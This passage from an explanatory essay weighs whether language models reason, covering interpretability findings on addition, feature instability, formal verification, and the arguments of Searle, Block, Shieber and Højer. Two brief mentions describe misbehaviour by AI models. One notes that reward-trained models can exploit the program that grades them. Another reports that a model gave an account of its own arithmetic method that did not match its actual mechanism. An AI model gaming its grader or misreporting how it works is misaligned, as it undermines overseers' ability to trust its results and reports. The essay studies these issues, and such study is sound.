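For 36 + 59, the model used two routes. One estimated the total at roughly 92, and the other worked out that a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, which the model had not used, so a tester can't discover the mechanism by asking. The mechanism also doesn't fit neatly into either side of the Natalia dispute. The last digit seems to come from a small table of stored facts, but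 the model had no stored answer to the whole sum in use, and combining the digit with an estimate lets it answer sums it need not have seen.

These results don't show how often the model works this way. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases were successes. The other prompts may involve similar mechanisms that the method missed, or different ones.

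### Whether an explanation survives rewording

An explanation of how a model processes one prompt may not hold for another. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small models from five families, each with at most about two billion parameters. They compared the twenty most active features before and after rewording a sentence. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen related to "culture" in the sense of growing microbes. After the request was paraphrased, the most active features related to workplace culture, so an inspector relying on them would have let the request through.

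In the worst-affected layer, replacing a single word with a synonym left only about 8 to 16 of the top twenty features in place, depending on the model. A complete rephrasing left about 2 to 11. If the features represent the model's mechanism and the meaning hasn't changed, most of them should have stayed active.

However, dictionary synonyms don't always fit the context, and the models themselves may process the new sentence differently, which could explain the result. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and report that GPT-2, one of the models, changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements. Some of the instability therefore comes from the model rather than the method used to interpret it.

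A second problem is that features describe the substitute network, which only approximates the model. Ladner and Althoff found that the two differed substantially in every layer of GPT-2, and more in the later ones. Researchers can reduce the risk of a wrong explanation by changing the features and checking the original model's answer, as in the Dallas experiment. They can also state in advance which features should be active on new prompts, so that the explanation can be shown to be wrong. Even with both precautions, an explanation of a few prompts does not cover every prompt.

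### Several mechanisms for the same evidence

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, and examining their internals can reveal the difference. Some networks that do modular addition use the rotation method described above, which researchers call the clock algorithm, while others use a variant called the pizza algorithm. The pizza algorithm averages the two inputs' positions on the circle before it works out the sum of the inputs, so each frequency gives a weak signal when the two positions are nearly opposite. In the clock algorithm, signal strength doesn't depend on the difference between the inputs.

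A harder problem arises when several explanations fit a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Many subnetworks reproduced a network's behaviour equally well, and a single subnetwork often had several acceptable interpretations.

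The exclusive-or function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same output in all four possible cases. The network's internal activity might distinguish them, but if a researcher is free to choose which neurons to group and how to label them, both descriptions may fit. This is another instance of Duhem's problem, because the choice of labels is an auxiliary assumption.

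Further interventions can eliminate some of the candidate explanations, since two that agree on ordinary inputs may predict different results after a change to an internal state. Some of the remaining differences don't matter. In the Dallas case, researchers might disagree about which features represent Texas and still agree that the model uses a representation of Texas to reach its answer. The objection is serious only when the remaining explanations include both recall and calculation. The researcher should then report that the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

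*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field doesn't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Until it does, researchers can disagree about whether two descriptions count as the same mechanism.

### What formal verification can guarantee

A program called a verifier can prove some facts about a network without anyone understanding the network's algorithm. The user specifies a set of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given one. The verifier calculates what range of values each layer could produce from that set and tries to prove that the output stays within acceptable limits. If it succeeds, the proof covers every input in the set, even when there are infinitely many and testing each one would be impossible.

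The calculated ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes x − x. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges will allow anything from −1 to 1, because it doesn't record that both numbers are the same. Better verifiers keep more of this information but need more computation. In a deep network, the extra width can accumulate until the guarantee is useless, much as it did in the shortest proofs about the largest of four numbers.

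Gross and colleagues point out that most such proofs also cover only inputs very close to particular examples. A proof that tiny changes to one photograph won't alter a network's classification of it doesn't show how the network will classify a different photograph. The proofs about networks that find the largest of four numbers cover every input, but those networks have only one layer.

Researchers have started to apply verifiers to explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms, tested on vision models, that search for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour and prove that this part agrees with the whole network across a continuous region of inputs. Ladner and Althoff do something similar for language models. They enclose all the synonyms of each word in a region and prove a limit on how far a substitute network can depart from the model there.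 Training the substitute to lower this limit reduced it by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. Even so, only two or three of the top twenty features were guaranteed to stay active.

Current verifiers can't yet carry the calculation through a complete language model, so each layer had to be treated separately. GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny by 2026 standards, so a guarantee of this kind for a leading model is still some way off.

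A faster verifier would still need a property stated in mathematical terms. Researchers can state "no synonym changes this answer" that way, at least for a fixed list of synonyms. They could do the same for "the answer depends on an intermediate representation of Texas" once they agree on which internal states count as that representation. They would have to narrow the claim "the model reasons" before trying to prove it, just as they must before testing it.

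## Whether the way a system is built settles if it understands

Some philosophers think that even a complete account of a program's steps would not settle whether the system running it understands anything. The best-known argument for this comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who was writing about programs that answered questions about short stories.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, set out to refute the claim that programs like the one built by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale literally understand stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't state this, and the program could give the same answer.

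Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes, but he has rules in English for which characters to hand back in response to those he receives. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers. In time the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and outsiders find both sets of answers equally good. Yet he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

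Searle's argument covers every program, because a person could follow any program's rules by hand. It still allows for thinking machines, since Searle regards the brain as a machine whose causal powers produce understanding. He holds that a program alone can't produce it. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees, as he understands English better than French and French better than German, but he says the computer has none.

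No behavioural test can provide evidence for or against this claim. The Chinese room, by stipulation, answers as a native speaker would, so any set of answers is equally probable from the room and from the speaker, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

The most common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. According to this reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. The system would then be inside him, and Searle argues that because he still wouldn't understand Chinese, neither would the system.

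That last step is weak, because a part can do something that the person can't. Part of the brain works out distances from small differences between the two eyes' images, and most people couldn't do the geometry if asked. Searle's better answer is that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He accuses his critics of assuming that the system understands because it passes the test. But they can fairly reply that he assumes the opposite, since what the system knows is the point in dispute.

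### Symbol grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated the difficulty as the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them and not only to the people who read its output. He compared the system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to objects through the senses and building the others from them. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can then pick out a zebra after reading that it is a horse with stripes.

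Experiments can test whether a lack of grounding affects a model's answers. Keller and Eisenmann attribute the mistakes about the transparent bag of popcorn to a lack of grounding, since a model trained only on text has never seen through a bag. A tester can look for similar mistakes and check whether training on images corrects them. Many leading models now accept images as well as text, but they receive an image as a series of tokens. Someone who accepts Searle's argument will object that these tokens are just more symbols, which the man in the room could also process by hand, and better answers about bags wouldn't address that objection.

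### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives a second argument, which doesn't assume that all programs lack understanding. He describes one program that plainly lacks intelligence and still passes the Turing test. Suppose the test is an hour-long typed conversation. Only finitely many conversations fit into that time, so a large enough team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say.

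The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, so it passes any test of that length. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes.

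Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Jones appears to be a genius, but we stop thinking so when we learn his method, even though his moves are as good as before. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block allows the process to differ from ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours. He thinks that denying their intelligence would be crude chauvinism, and he rules out only some processes, such as looking up prepared replies. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its own right. So Block's verdict on a language model depends on what researchers find inside it, whereas Searle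 holds that no finding about its program could show that it understands.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. One might try to expose the machine by asking about this morning's news, since its programmers wrote all its replies in advance. Block had already considered that question and answered that the programmers could give the machine the personality of a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years.

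### How large the table would be

Block also estimated the size of his list. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. This doesn't trouble him, because he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly. Under that definition, an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, so the definition fails if such a machine is even logically possible. The size of the list does matter a great deal, though, when testing machines that can actually be built.

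In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque, who later proposed the Winograd schemas, imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room with a book. People hand in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person uses the first number to find a chapter, the second to find a section within it, and so on to the twentieth, where the book gives the total. The person gets the total without adding, just as someone would by phoning a friend for the answer.

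The book needs an entry for every possible list, or (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ totals. (The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each would have to store even more.) A partial book wouldn't help. One with 10²⁰ entries, about the most anyone could build when Levesque was writing, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a random list.

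A second book, the size of a pamphlet, has a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for using it. To combine 7 with 58, for example, the person writes 58 as 058 and looks up 7 and 8, which gives 15. The 5 is the last digit of the answer. Looking up the 1 with the next digit, 5, gives 06, so the answer is 065. Further instructions extend this to a column of twenty digits and then to ten columns. According to Levesque, someone who memorizes this book is adding, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know that the marks are numbers.

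If a person in the room gets random lists right without a calculator or outside help, we can infer that they are following a procedure, even though we can't see it. The second book also includes a table, so using it involves both looking up and calculating. The proportion can vary, since a bigger table would need fewer steps. The language model that added 36 and 59 also combined the two, using an estimate and a stored last digit.

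The same reasoning gives a tester some protection against hidden training data. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each. The sum of two ten-digit numbers takes about 34 bits to store, so the model could store at most about 500 billion sums, or roughly one in 100 million of them, counting a + b and b + a as one. Whatever was in the training data, a model that only looks up whole sums will almost certainly fail on a random one. This puts an upper limit on the denominator of the likelihood ratio, but only for storage of complete answers, because a stored procedure for addition would easily fit.

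Levesque also wants to use this against Searle. He argues that whether someone who memorizes a rulebook for Chinese learns Chinese depends on the book, and that any book small enough to exist might teach it. The comparison is less convincing here because a person who follows the pamphlet is adding whether or not they know it, while we normally expect someone who understands Chinese to know that a question is about dogs. Levesque notes that a translation manual teaches Chinese only to readers who already know what "dog" means, and that AI would need a book that teaches Chinese as a first language. His argument rules out the giant table but does not solve Harnad's problem.

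### A limit on memorized conversation

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a conversation a table could sustain. The calculations for Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, assume that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, or about 16.7 bits a second. Every extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. The longest test that a table can pass is

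log₂(bits the machine can store) / (bits of conversation per second)

Shieber generously allows one bit of storage in every Planck volume (a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres) of a machine as large as the age of the universe permits.

| Machine | Longest test |
|---|---|
| As large as the age of the universe permits | 36.6 seconds |
| The same in a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| As large as possible if signals must cross it during the test | about 27 seconds |
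| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The exact figures depend on how much information a sentence carries, but even if the first figure were ten times too low, the limit would be about six minutes, well short of Block's hour.

Block suggests ways to shrink the machine. The programmers could restrict the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or combine a smaller table with tricks like those of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. He thinks such a hybrid might do as well as an ordinary person who is bored and only half listening. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) requires, as a ground rule for this debate, that the table be exhaustive and not rely on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That is fair when the question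 is whether a table alone could pass. But a language model isn't an exhaustive table and could well be a hybrid, so Shieber's limit shows only that a model that converses for an hour does more than look up whole conversations, not that it is intelligent.

Descartes had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, he took the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances as evidence of reason, because he thought no fixed mechanism could produce it. The size arguments support him about tables, but other mechanisms might still produce this ability.

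Block's and Shieber's views are compatible. A high thermometer reading is strong evidence of fever, but the reading isn't the fever, and someone could produce it by holding the thermometer in hot tea. Similarly, good conversation can be strong evidence of intelligence, even though Block is right that intelligence doesn't consist in it. Shieber accepts that passing a Turing test doesn't logically entail intelligence, but argues that the test can still reveal whatever further conditions intelligence requires.

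### "It only predicts the next word"

Many sceptics about language models argue from how the models are built. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked who first walked on the Moon. On their account, it answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words most often complete such a sentence in its training text. They add that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers, and conclude that models generate text from learned associations and don't reason.

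The astrology example proves little, because a person taught only astrology would also give astrological answers, and could still reason well from false beliefs. The Moon example is better, since recall probably explains that answer. But recall can't explain a correct answer to a sum of two ten-digit numbers that appears nowhere in the training text. The text contains no completions of that sum to count, so the model has to get its probabilities from something other than how often each ending appears.

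Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives a more precise version of the argument. A language model has a finite vocabulary and can take in at most L tokens of context. For each context x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Mathematicians call such a map a Markov kernel, and Højer writes it κ(· | x). If the model respected logic, the kernel would have two properties:

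distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε, for every change t that preserves the logic
κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, whenever y follows from x by a given rule

The distance measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The first property means that renaming Natalia should hardly affect the probabilities of what comes next. The second means that a model given the premises "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" should assign nearly all the probability to the conclusion "Socrates is mortal". Both ε and δ would be zero in a perfectly logical model.

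Training adjusts the model to match the probabilities in its training text, and nothing in this procedure or in the transformer's design enforces either property. Højer concludes that any logic in the output comes from regularities in the data. He therefore wants researchers to replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalizing from a sample, when they describe what models do.

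He is right that the design doesn't guarantee logical consistency, but that doesn't show that the model isn't reasoning. A kernel specifies which outputs a system gives and with what probabilities, not how the system arrives at them. Levesque's two books, if both could exist, would have exactly the same kernel, because each gives the correct total with probability 1. Yet a person using one book is looking up answers, while a person using the other is adding.

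People lack this guarantee too. Højer takes the idea of invariance partly from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who used it as a standard for rational decisions. Their experiments showed that people violate it, for example by choosing differently when a doctor describes the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. If any violation ruled out reasoning, we would have to conclude that hardly anyone reasons.

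The training objective doesn't determine which algorithm a model learns either. Keller and Eisenmann call the belief that a simple objective implies simple processing a misconception, and compare training with evolution. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The comparison is suggestive, but the network that adds modulo 113 is better evidence. It first memorized sums and later replaced them with a general method, while its objective stayed the same throughout training, so nobody could have told from the objective alone which of the two it was using.

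The premise that language models are built only to predict the next word is also incomplete for recent models, because developers train reasoning models further by rewarding good answers. This training doesn't prove that the models reason, since a model can earn a reward by recalling the answer or exploiting the program that marks it. Designing a system to reason, or calling it a reasoning model, doesn't guarantee that it does. Intel designed the Pentium to divide, but early versions of the chip got some quotients wrong.

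The experiments Højer cites are better evidence. Models fail when a tester changes irrelevant details, and in one study even reasoning traces that made no sense improved performance on certain tasks. These results count against particular claims about reasoning, but they come from testing models, and a different model with the same training objective might not produce them. His ε and δ could also make such tests easier to compare, but he says measuring them would only illustrate how stable the kernel is. If even a model with ε and δ close to zero wouldn't count as reasoning, the disagreement is no longer about how well models follow logic.

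### Two questions about construction

People who argue about how a system is built may be asking what it will do in untested cases, and knowing how it is built is often excellent evidence about that. Eight checks and a wiring diagram are enough to verify every sum an adder will ever do, and a transformer's fixed depth limits what it can track in a single pass. We can check the premises of such arguments, and their predictions can turn out to be false.

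People who ask whether the way a system is built settles if it understands may be asking whether construction is part of what "understands" means. Suppose researchers one day explain a language model completely, and two of them, Ruth and Omar, agree on the whole explanation. They agree that the model passes every test of fractions either of them can devise, using an internal representation of quantities that it also uses to solve problems about dividing cakes and reading maps. Ruth says the model understands fractions, because understanding means using such a representation well. Omar says it doesn't, because its symbols have no connection to real cakes.

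Let M be the mechanism they agree on, U the claim that having M amounts to understanding, and E the result of any experiment on the model. Then

P(E | M and U) = P(E | M and not U)

The result depends on the mechanism and on what the experimenter does, and U adds nothing to either. Ruth and Omar therefore make the same predictions about every new question and every change to the model's internal states. The likelihood ratio between their views is 1 whatever the result, so more data won't reduce their disagreement.

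They can still give each other reasons, such as Block's Martians for not demanding a mechanism like ours and Jones's chess games for not ignoring the mechanism altogether. Block also draws on Hilary Putnam's account of words for natural kinds. Fool's gold looks like gold but isn't, because "gold" refers to whatever substance the real samples are made of. If "understanding" similarly refers to whatever process goes on in people, then discoveries about brains and about models are relevant to whether a model understands. But Ruth can accept those discoveries and still deny that "understanding" works like "gold". A survey could show how most people use the word, but she could accept the result and still think they use it badly.

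In real disputes, the two sides usually also disagree about what the model can do. Most people who say that a model doesn't really understand fractions expect it to fail on some problems, and most who say that it does expect it to cope. Asking both sides to name a problem on which they predict different results separates that disagreement from the one about what counts as understanding. Any problem they name is worth testing, but if they can't name one, another benchmark won't resolve their dispute.
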